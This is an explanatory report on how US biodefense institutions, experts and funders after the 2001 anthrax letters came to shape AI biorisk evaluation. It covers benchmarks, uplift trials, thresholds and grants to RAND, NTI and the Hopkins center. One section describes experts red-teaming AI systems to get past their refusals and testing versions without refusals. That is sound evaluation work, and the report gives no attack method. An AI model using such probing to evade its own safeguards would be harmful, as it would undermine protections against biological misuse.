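# From post-2001 biodefense to AI biorisk assessment: institutions, experts and inherited assumptions

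## What was built after the 2001 anthrax letters, and what is an AI biorisk evaluation?

Biodefense refers to government programs that detect, deter and respond to deliberate biological attacks. It is part of biosecurity, the wider effort to prevent the misuse or release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge. The United States greatly expanded its modest 1990s biodefense programs after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001. A community of government scientists, contractors and policy analysts grew up around the new programs. Two decades later, companies began to release AI systems that could answer expert questions about biology, and some members of that community started helping to test whether such systems could help someone cause serious biological harm. A test of this kind is called an AI biorisk evaluation. Biodefense and AI biorisk evaluation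 both concern attacks that have almost never happened, and critics ask whether biodefense experts overstated the danger and passed that habit on to AI evaluators.

### The letters and the FBI's finding

In September and October 2001 someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two United States senators and to media organizations in New York City and Florida. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died, including two postal workers in Washington. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 10,000 people took preventive antibiotics, 35 postal facilities and mailrooms were contaminated, and one Washington mail center stayed shut for more than two years.

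The notes in the envelopes carried the date of the September 11 attacks and threatened America and Israel in the name of Allah, which suggested that foreign terrorists had sent them. For years investigators could not tell whether they were looking for a state, an organization or one person. In 2007, genetic tests developed for the case traced the spores to a single batch at the Army's biodefense laboratory, the United States Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had created and maintained that batch, and the FBI concluded that he alone had mailed the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court heard the evidence. The government closed the case in February 2010, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* repeated that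 Ivins had acted alone.

A committee of outside scientists then checked the laboratory work and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee thought the FBI had overstated the strength of the science but did not contradict the bureau's conclusion about Ivins. The case against him therefore also depends on non-genetic evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

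### Concern in the 1990s, money after 2001

US officials were worried about biological attacks well before the 2001 anthrax letters. In January 1999 President Clinton announced that he would ask Congress for nearly $1.4 billion to counter chemical and biological terrorism, more than double the spending of two years earlier, according to the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999). In the official text of the speech, *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), Clinton joked that he was relieved the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had gathered a panel of experts on bioterrorism, because now nobody would think the president was just reading too many novels. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dated the administration's push from about the time Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a bioterrorist attack on New York. It also reported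 that his defense secretary, William Cohen, thought such an attack would eventually come.

The evidence behind the alarm was thin, and officials partly admitted this. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told reporters on the day of the speech that the government did not know of any imminent attack, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno* (1999). *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2016), a history, argues that the threat had become "received knowledge" by the end of the Clinton years despite informed dissent inside and outside the administration. Post-2001 biodefense was therefore a surge in an effort that already had officials, budget lines and a central claim.

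Federal biodefense spending rose sharply after the letters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) puts it at $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001, which ended days before doctors diagnosed the first victim, and at $5.0 billion the next year. Spending peaked at $9.5 billion in 2005, including a one-time sum of about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for medical countermeasures. The health department's share rose from $324 million to almost $3 billion in a single year. By June 2007 the government had spent or allocated more than $40 billion. Investigators traced the spores to the Army's laboratory that same year, so Congress and the Bush administration had built most of the program without knowing who the attacker was.

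"Biodefense spending" is a loose category. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense money over fiscal years 2001 to 2014, using a budget request for the last year. Only $13.9 billion, about 18 percent, went to programs with no purpose other than biodefense. The rest paid for things like hospital readiness and basic research on infectious disease, which would also be useful in an ordinary epidemic. The larger figure therefore overstates the cost of the bioterrorism scare several times over.

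A large part of the money went to medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and the research behind them. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded at least 60 major initiatives in fiscal years 2002 to 2004, according to its ten-year review, *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, along with eight regional research centers and eleven high-containment laboratories. Money also went to detection, including BioWatch, a federal program meant to give early warning of a released agent, which cost about $747 million from 2007 to 2014 by Sell and Watson's figures. Threat assessment, which means judging which agents and attackers deserve attention, was much cheaper. The Department of Homeland Security's program of that name cost about $120 million over the four years to 2014.

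Policy analysts also specialized in the new programs. Sell and Watson worked at a think tank, the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore, and their article was the tenth in a series once titled "Billions for Biodefense". A successor article, *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017), lists programs to stockpile drugs, plan emergency responses and establish norms against the use of weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that less than 2 percent of total funding since 2001 went to prevention in the strict sense, meaning stopping states or terrorists from acquiring biological weapons at all.

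### White House attention comes and goes

The White House staff overseeing this system has been much less stable than the programs under it. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each disbanded a White House biodefense team early in their presidencies and rebuilt one when a biological threat appeared, according to Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020). Obama's team formed a pandemic directorate after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, disbanded it in 2018. Kenneth Bernard, a retired rear admiral who had advised both Clinton and Bush on health security, blamed the system rather than "one or two biased people".

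The pattern has since repeated. Congress required a permanent Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, but according to Think Global Health, both that office and the National Security Council's separate biosecurity directorate were empty after the directorate's head resigned in July 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House revived the pandemic office in the spring of 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. NOTUS found that the office restarted with one person, and KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* now lists a director. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants described a "boom-and-bust cycle" of high-level White House interest that has lasted nearly thirty years and six administrations.

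For at least part of that time the money did not follow the attention. With BioShield's irregular lump sums set aside, Sell and Watson's table shows civilian biodefense at between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013, through a change of president and through the FBI's announcement that the culprit was an insider. Career scientists and contractors could keep working while the White House offices above them emptied and filled. (The Livermore participants did complain of boom and bust in research funding as well. They also noted that the national biodefense strategy written after Covid-19 remains in force, whatever has happened to the staff.)

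AI is now one of the reasons to rebuild biodefense. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* recommends more biodefense staff and names threats that AI could create or drive. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, citing the Washington Post, reported that up to 30 White House experts worked on biological threats under Joe Biden and that at times since then nobody has worked on them full-time. It also reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The White House replied that its commitment to addressing the risk was clear and ongoing. In such briefings, the company that builds the system also supplies much of the evidence about it, largely from AI biorisk evaluations.

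### Four kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed exam with known answers. A harmless question might be which of four changes would fix bread dough that has failed to rise in a cold kitchen. The real exams cover laboratory practice and the biology of disease. Evaluators put the same questions to human specialists and compare the scores. A benchmark is quick to run on every new model, but it measures whether the model can pick or state a right answer, not whether a person could do anything with that answer.

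In red-teaming, experts play the adversary and probe the system for dangerous results. For example, a teacher might pose as a student and rephrase requests until a tutoring program reveals exam answers it is supposed to withhold. A biologist similarly tests whether they can get past the system's refusals and whether the answers they get are correct and useful. The result is largely an expert's judgment, so it depends on who the expert is. Biodefense specialists had practice at this kind of role-play before AI. When the Department of Justice explained why an earlier anthrax suspect's knowledge of mail attacks was weak evidence against him, it noted that people in the biodefense community often wrote such scenarios for training exercises.

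An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a harmful or proxy task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. This improvement is called uplift. A proxy task is a safe substitute for a dangerous one that nobody can ethically test. Suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf that will satisfy a judge. Half of them, chosen at random, may use only the internet, and the other half may also use an AI system. If 20 people in the internet group succeed and 30 in the AI group do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The 95 percent confidence interval on that difference runs from about 1 point to about 39, so even a trial of 100 people leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The choice of measure also affects how large the uplift looks, since a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent is a tripling but only two percentage points.

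In agent tasks, the AI system works without a human helper. Evaluators give it tools, such as a code editor and a web browser, and a job with many steps. A harmless example would be to clean a bakery's sales records, use them to forecast sales, and produce next week's flour order. The score depends on whether the finished product is right. In biology, these tasks are mostly computer work, like analyzing data or planning an experiment, and a good score is little evidence that anyone could carry out the physical steps.

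All four need a threat model, an explicit description of who would attack, with what skills and means, by what steps, and to what effect. An uplift trial with novices makes sense if the feared attacker is a novice. If the FBI was right, the sender of the 2001 letters was a specialist with access to a government laboratory, and a trial with novices would not have measured how much an AI system could have helped him.

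### From a score to a decision

Developers use thresholds to turn these results into decisions. A developer first identifies a capability of concern, an AI ability that could enable serious biological harm, and often classes it under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. It then sets the level of that ability at which it will act. This level is usually described in words, for instance that the system could significantly help a person with basic scientific training to cause serious harm. Next it chooses tests to indicate whether a system has reached that level. If the results suggest that it has, the developer must add safeguards before release, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the system, or stronger protection against theft of the model. It may also delay the release or keep the system in-house.

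Test results are hard to match to the wording of a threshold, because no benchmark score means "significantly help". Evaluators can often use an easy test to rule danger out, since a system that fails basic questions is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Once systems pass all the easy tests, the developer has to run a slower study, such as an uplift trial, or add safeguards as a precaution without knowing whether the system has reached the threshold. Results also depend on which version of the system is tested. A version trained to refuse may look harmless even when its underlying ability is considerable, so evaluators often test a version without refusals to measure the ability, and then test the protected version to see whether the safeguards hold.

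### Expected harm and worst-case ranking

How cautious a threshold should be depends on how one compares a likely small harm with an unlikely enormous one. Expected harm is probability times harm, added up over the possible outcomes. Worst-case ranking orders risks by how bad the worst outcome would be and leaves probability out. The two can disagree, as with this invented pair:

| | Chance in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
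| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk A | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Risk B | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

By expected harm, A is ten times as serious as B. Worst-case ranking puts B first, and would do so even if B's chance were one in a billion, which is the main objection to the method. But it does not need a probability that nobody can supply. If B's true chance were 1 in 10,000, the two risks would tie, and experience barely helps distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. The chance of going a hundred years without the event is 99 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second.

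Writers on biodefense have not always separated the likelihood of an attack from the harm it would do. The review *Biosurveillance* calls a bioterrorist incident "a low probability but high-cost event" and a few sentences later reports that most people think BioWatch is worth its cost if the probability remains high. Participants in the Livermore workshop agreed that the bioterrorism threat had generally been low for thirty years, but the workshop's summary concedes that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". The explanation matters for AI because a system that supplies some of the necessary skill could raise the probability of an attack a good deal if would-be attackers have mostly lacked that skill, but much less if they have mostly preferred bombs, as many of the participants thought.

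## Which organizations and people moved from biodefense into AI biorisk work?

By 2024 at least four American organizations with a record in biodefense or national security were working on AI biorisk: a center at Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the contractor Gryphon Scientific, and RAND, a policy research organization. The first three were founded in the years around the anthrax letters, while RAND was founded in 1948 and came to this field late. Their staff do different jobs, only some of which involve testing an AI system.

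### The Johns Hopkins center

The epidemiologist D.A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998 as the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. According to the center's *Our History*, it was the first organization outside government to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. The staff published medical guidance on the six diseases that most worried biodefense planners, started a journal, and helped run Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. The center says Dark Winter greatly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine.

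The center's staff also lobbied for federal biodefense funding, according to CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003). UPMC (2003), the Pittsburgh hospital system that took in the center that year, credited the center's faculty with a major role in raising federal bioterrorism funding from $8 million in 1998 to $4.5 billion in 2003. The $8 million must be one narrow part of the budget, since President Clinton requested nearly $1.4 billion to counter chemical and biological terrorism in January 1999. In UPMC's announcement, the center's chief executive, Tara O'Toole, called bioterrorism "the greatest national security threat of the 21st century", two decades before anyone asked the center's leaders about AI.

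The center kept largely the same staff when it moved to Pittsburgh. UPMC made an unsolicited offer with an endowment, and according to CIDRAP News, all four full-time faculty members and 16 administrative staff left Johns Hopkins. (UPMC counted eight faculty.) The headquarters stayed in Baltimore. University Times' *Top bioterrorism experts join Pitt, UPMC to establish center* (2003) reported that the old center would close after October, and the new one opened on November 1 as the Center for Biosecurity. It later became the Center for Health Security and returned to Johns Hopkins in January 2017, as Baltimore Fishbowl reported the next month. The center's own history doesn't mention the Pittsburgh years.

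Thomas Inglesby has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security through all its name changes. He is a physician who trained in infectious diseases, helped Henderson and O'Toole set up the center, was its deputy director by 2003, and directs it now. According to the center's *Tom Inglesby, MD*, he also chaired an advisory board on preparedness at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2010 to 2019, and worked on the federal Covid-19 response in 2021 and 2022, including as the White House testing coordinator.

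Inglesby began addressing AI publicly in November 2023. In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, his testimony to Congress that month, he warned that AI could make it easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create something entirely new that starts a pandemic. Three months later he chaired a panel on Capitol Hill with speakers from the National Security Council, the Department of Energy and OpenAI, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. His colleague Jassi Pannu testified about AI and biology to a House subcommittee in December 2025 (Pannu 2025, in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*).

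The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* still lists the two dangers as the minimum governments should address. Between November 2023 and October 2025, the center produced 13 policy documents on the subject, most of them replies to federal requests for comment. It has also published papers on which AI capabilities deserve the most concern, including one co-authored by Inglesby. All of this is advice about what evaluators should look for. The center's list of its AI work includes no chatbot tests of its own.

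### The Nuclear Threat Initiative

Media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001, mainly to reduce nuclear dangers. Margaret Hamburg, the first head of its biological program, said in an interview with NTI that it also took on biology because Nunn knew how large the Soviet Union's biological weapons program had been and thought advances in biology might put such weapons within reach of terrorists.

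Hamburg came to the subject through public health. She was New York City's health commissioner when terrorists first bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and then started a city program to prepare for bioterrorism. She told the National Library of Medicine's *Biography* that the program treated an attack as the extreme end of the range of infectious disease threats. At NTI she likewise argued that the systems for detecting and handling an outbreak are largely the same whether it is deliberate, accidental or natural. Much of the NTI program's early work was ordinary disease control. It helped create a surveillance network among Middle Eastern countries that distrusted each other, and a fund that let the World Health Organization send investigators to an outbreak without first raising money.

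Margaret Hamburg left to run the Food and Drug Administration from 2009 to 2015, joined NTI's board in 2017, and returned as interim head of the biological program in February 2021. According to NTI, her predecessor, Beth Cameron, had gone to the White House to rebuild its biodefense office. NTI's *Margaret Hamburg, M.D* lists Hamburg's later posts, which are in science diplomacy and intelligence advice. She matters to this history because she built a program that others later turned toward AI.

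Jaime Yassif, a biophysicist, oversaw part of the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction. She then ran biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before joining NTI as a senior fellow. An NTI announcement says Open Philanthropy funded her projects there. According to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she later led its biological program, stepped down at the end of 2025, and stayed on for a time as a consultant. Among these careers, hers is the clearest example of a move from government biodefense to philanthropy and then to AI policy.

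NTI's main AI project is a standing group of experts that first met in 2024. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes two working groups, one on AI tools for designing biological molecules and one on risk assessment and evaluations. The forum names 19 of its members. Only one of them, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, works for a leading developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the others work outside the United States, at universities and institutes in countries such as India, China, Nigeria and Jordan, so the forum extends well beyond the American biodefense community. So far it has produced statements, recommendations and regular reviews of new AI tools.

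### Gryphon Scientific

Gryphon Scientific is the strongest case of biodefense specialists moving directly into AI biorisk testing. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, had led a team that built detectors for biological agents at a Boston biotechnology firm. From December 2002 to March 2003 he was a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq, where he took part in more than 50 inspections and ran the UN's biological laboratory, according to *Rocco Casagrande*, a speaker's biography. American investigators later found no stockpiles of biological weapons there, so his early career may have taught him more than how to find threats.

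Gryphon began work in 2005. Deloitte lists among its clients the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Department of State, and civilian health agencies that wanted help with laboratory capacity and workplace safety. Some of its projects raised questions similar to those its staff would later ask about chatbots. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more harmful or more contagious, and the National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon to weigh the risks and benefits. According to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, one of the four parts of the resulting 2016 assessment dealt with the misuse of information from the research. In 2019 Gryphon researchers estimated that a new biotechnology reaches people with fairly little skill or money less than four and a half years after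 its discovery, and that this time might fall below three and a half years by the end of the next decade.

AI companies came to Gryphon for this experience. Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had first approached his firm to red-team its systems. Gryphon had worked for AI developers since February 2023. Its staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity, also wrote reusable evaluations. For another Anthropic project, they brought together more than 20 biosecurity experts to list the kinds of misuse that developers should prevent. This gave biosecurity specialists a say in which dangers Anthropic would train its models to avoid and how to test for them.

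Casagrande presented the danger in two different ways that year. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) says he brought a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials next to the White House. He told them that a chatbot had given him the recipe for turning the contents into something that could cause a deadly pandemic. The RAND commentary presents the episode as a sign of how quickly AI had broken down the barriers to building biological weapons. His written statement in December supports a weaker conclusion. He wrote that chatbots could give useful and accurate information, but that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to establish how much they would help an attacker compared with other sources.

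In late April 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets. Casagrande became a managing director at Deloitte, and *Rocco Casagrande*, his speaker's page for the CES technology trade show, describes him as a leader in methods for making advanced AI models safer. Deloitte wrote in its account of the purchase that Gryphon "pioneered AI safety". That claim is too broad, since computer scientists had worked on AI safety for years before 2023, but Gryphon was early in testing chatbots for biological risk.

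### RAND

RAND began as a research project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It had worked on defense and public policy for half a century before the anthrax letters and the biodefense boom that followed. It later hired people from the biodefense community, most prominently Jason Matheny, who became its president in July 2022.

Matheny had earlier worked at the Center for Biosecurity, as the Hopkins center was called when it was at Pittsburgh. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) gives no dates or title for that job and lists it beside posts at the World Bank, Oxford and Princeton. He later directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Just before joining RAND, he led White House policy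 on technology and national security. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he also served on White House committees on AI and biosecurity and co-led the federal government's 2016 plan for AI research. He came to RAND with at least as much experience in AI and intelligence as in biosecurity.

Within about a year and a half of his arrival, RAND ran an experiment with Gryphon on whether a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack on paper. RAND now has a team that specializes in AI and biology, and not all of its members come from post-2001 biodefense. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND strategy on the subject in August 2026, earned her doctorate in cancer research and turned to biosecurity after Covid-19 arrived about six months into her first federal job. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she says she later worked at the White House science office and then at the National Institute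 of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she built up the government's ability to evaluate AI models for threats to national security.

The table lists the four organizations and five careers. "Same method" means that people applied a biodefense method to AI, for example by asking specialists to imagine what an attacker would need.

| Organization or person | Role in the 2000s | Role in AI assessment | What continued |
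| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biodefense research, exercises and advocacy | Advises on rules and on which capabilities to test | Same body, some of the same people |
| NTI | Disease surveillance and biological threat reduction | Brings experts together and reviews new tools | Same body |
| Gryphon Scientific, now part of Deloitte | Risk assessment for government clients | Red-teams models and writes evaluations | Same people and method under a new owner |
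| RAND | Defense and public policy research | Runs experiments and proposes safeguards | Same body, but a new field of work |
| Thomas Inglesby | Deputy director, then a leader of the Center for Biosecurity | Testifies and writes about capabilities of concern | Same person, same body |
| Rocco Casagrande | UN inspector, then founder of Gryphon | Tests models and advises their developers | Same person and method |
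| Jason Matheny | Biosecurity among several research posts | Heads an organization that studies AI biorisk | Same person in a different role |
| Jaime Yassif | Early work in science and international security | Led NTI's biological program as it took up AI | Same person |
| Margaret Hamburg | Head of NTI's biological program | No testing role; built the program that took up AI | Same body, through her successors |

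Of the five people, only Casagrande has a record of testing AI models himself. Inglesby and Yassif have mostly influenced policy, and Matheny has run an organization whose staff do the research. These five are also a poor sample of the field, because they were easy to trace as prominent people. A list of junior evaluators might well include more biologists like Guerra, who arrived after 2020.

### Evaluators who came from elsewhere

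Several important groups did not grow out of post-2001 biodefense. The nonprofit SecureBio writes difficult tests of practical virology knowledge. Its co-founder Kevin Esvelt is an MIT biologist best known for his work on gene editing. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models for several kinds of danger, including biological misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams for testing dangerous capabilities, which include machine learning engineers as well as biologists. The companies set up these teams because they were releasing powerful models.

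No public register records who carried out AI biorisk evaluations, so any estimate of each group's share is rough. The work can be divided into three parts: running the tests, writing them, and deciding which dangers they should cover.

Developers almost certainly run the large majority of tests. They have the model before anyone else, and they repeat tests on successive versions. They also control access to the versions that have not been trained to refuse requests. Government institutes and contractors test some important models, but usually by agreement with the developer and for a limited time.

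Test writing is more evenly divided. OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited specialist questions to Gryphon or its successor at Deloitte. Both have also used tests from SecureBio, and they write others in-house. Biodefense veterans therefore do a substantial share of this work, perhaps a third of the specialist material, though that figure is a guess based on the names developers credit and could easily be off by a factor of two.

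Their share is probably largest at the third stage. Gryphon's workshops for Anthropic, the Hopkins center's papers on priorities and NTI's working group all deal with which harms deserve attention. Older organizations already had contacts and reports when governments and companies began asking. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* shows how easily an existing agenda can expand to include AI. The commission, a group of former senior policymakers formed in 2014, held a meeting on AI in June 2026 and then made AI the sixteenth item on its list of technologies that biodefense needs.

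People from outside biodefense may still see the danger the same way. Guerra came to the field through Covid-19, yet her RAND strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the size of that pandemic. She supports this choice with natural examples, including the 1918 influenza and smallpox, rather than the bioterrorism scenarios of the 1990s. She may have picked up this focus from older colleagues or reached it from the history of disease. The same uncertainty applies to SecureBio and the developers' teams. Showing that biodefense passed on an assumption would require evidence of how the idea reached them, because people without that background can arrive at the same worry by themselves.

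### What the White House lost

The White House used to have some of this expertise, but Joe Biden's biosecurity team of up to 30 people shrank after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and at times it had no full-time staff. Former officials, speaking anonymously in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said the team coordinated the many federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior leaders. No single agency is responsible for biosecurity, so losing even a small team of central coordinators can do disproportionate damage.

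The White House pandemic office had no staff left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health. Gerald Parker, who headed the National Security Council's biosecurity directorate, resigned the next month. He had once commanded the Army laboratory to which investigators traced the 2001 anthrax. CBS News reported that he had also worked for the health and homeland security departments and had led the government's advisory board on risky biological research. According to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025), infectious disease experts had been relieved when he was selected for a White House role. He was one of the most experienced people from the older biodefense community, and he left just as AI companies were beginning to treat their own models as possible biological risks.

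The losses went beyond the White House. The former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that reorganizations had broken up the parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. The National Institutes of Health has lost roughly 20 percent of its workforce since January 2025, and managers at its infectious disease institute told staff to delete the word "biodefense" from the institute's website, according to *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026).

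Instead of a large team, the White House used a changing group of stand-ins. The former officials listed a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from the outside research organization RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the subject, and an Air Force doctor. Government experts also met with AI companies. In July 2025, a year before its recent round of briefings, OpenAI hosted more than 50 of them at its San Francisco headquarters.

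That last number also shows that the agencies still had expert scientists even when hardly anyone at the White House was coordinating them. A White House official dismissed one of the larger team's products, a Biden-era policy on screening orders for genetic material, as inadequate despite all the staff who had worked on it. But the administration had promised a replacement by August 2025 and had not published one more than a year later. The official did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing.

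Former officials have continued their work at universities and think tanks. Guerra moved from NIST to RAND, though she described the move as a way to continue her work and did not blame the cuts. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a long Harvard report on national policy, covers the evaluation of biological AI systems. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, and her co-authors include Beth Cameron and Shankar Sundaram, who had both led biodefense work at the National Security Council. Former officials can still advise the government, but they cannot order an agency to act and do not routinely see classified intelligence.

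The cuts have probably increased the government's reliance on outside experts, but nobody has measured by how much. Washington already relied heavily on think tanks and contractors, such as the Hopkins center and Gryphon, when its own teams were fully staffed. The larger change may be that fewer officials are available to question what outsiders tell them, which matters most when the outsider is an AI company with models to sell. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's own expertise.

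Public debate draws on the same small group of experts. In July 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* invited three specialists to discuss AI and biological weapons: Yassif, Allison Berke of RAND, and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House. In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, Wain-Hobson objected that Berke readily agreed that AI could start a pandemic without explaining how she knew, and that none of the three called for government intervention. He has long opposed risky virus research and his account is openly hostile, but his first objection is a fair one to raise with any expert discussing an event that has never happened.

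## Who paid for the field, and did the money steer it?

In the 2000s, federal agencies and a few private foundations paid for most of the biosecurity specialists' work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been a major private funder since 2016, and AI developers began hiring the specialists in 2023. Critics say this money influenced what the specialists study and conclude. The funders and specialists reply that it paid for important work that few others would support.

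### Federal contracts and the Sloan Foundation

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started its biosecurity program in 2000, before the anthrax letters, and spent $44.1 million on it over ten years. It funded the Johns Hopkins center during its Pittsburgh years, police training through Interpol, and an influential National Academies report on biological research that others could misuse. By 2009, Carnegie Corporation, another foundation, had put more than $11.5 million into work on biological weapons (Carnegie Corporation, 2009). Both foundations spent far less than the government. Sloan's ten-year total was less than 1 percent of what Washington spent on biodefense in fiscal year 2002 alone.

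Sloan nevertheless says its program drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefense funding rose by more than 2,000 percent from 2000 to 2010. If funding started anywhere near the $1.3 billion of fiscal year 2001, a rise that large would have taken it above $27 billion a year, almost three times its actual peak. The anthrax letters are also a much more likely cause of the increase than a foundation's grants. *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall, 2012), the book-length history of the program, is no more independent, because Gronvall wrote it at the center Sloan had funded, and the center published it.

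Federal money also had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the center's heavy reliance on government grants and contracts limited its independence and took up much of its senior staff's time, leaving it less able to work on what it considered most important. The government already influenced the center's agenda, and any later funder had to compete with that influence.

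Sloan ended its program in 2010, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations also left the field. Paula Olsiewski, a program director at Sloan, later described the program to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), she knew of no estimates of how likely a bioterrorist attack was. Three of the five experts she suggested GiveWell talk to (D.A. Henderson, Thomas Inglesby and Gigi Gronvall) came from the center Sloan had supported.

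### Open Philanthropy's grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and focuses particularly on catastrophes that could threaten all of humanity. Its largest early biosecurity grant, $16 million over three years, went to the Johns Hopkins center in January 2017. The grant was to raise the center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million.

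RAND received its biosecurity gift in 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the gift was made in May and was worth $10 million, but Open Philanthropy later listed it at $14 million, as did Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The difference may be because the funder revised the amount after awarding the grant, as it has with others. The table shows the main grants to the three organizations.

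| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Grant page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins center | January 2017 | $16.0 million | General support and work on catastrophic pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins center | September 2019 | $20.2 million | The same, plus a program for young specialists | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins center | September 2022 | $3.9 million | Doctoral training | Good Ventures |
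| Johns Hopkins center | 2023 | $10.0 million | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | October 2017 | $6.0 million | Biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | November 2018 | $1.9 million | Catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | By August 2020 | $8.0 million | Biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | 2023 | $7.8 million | Catastrophic biological risks, including the safety of gene synthesis | Open Philanthropy |
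| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and research | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14.0 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and research | Good Ventures |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6.0 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
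| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology, a graduate school and China studies | Good Ventures |

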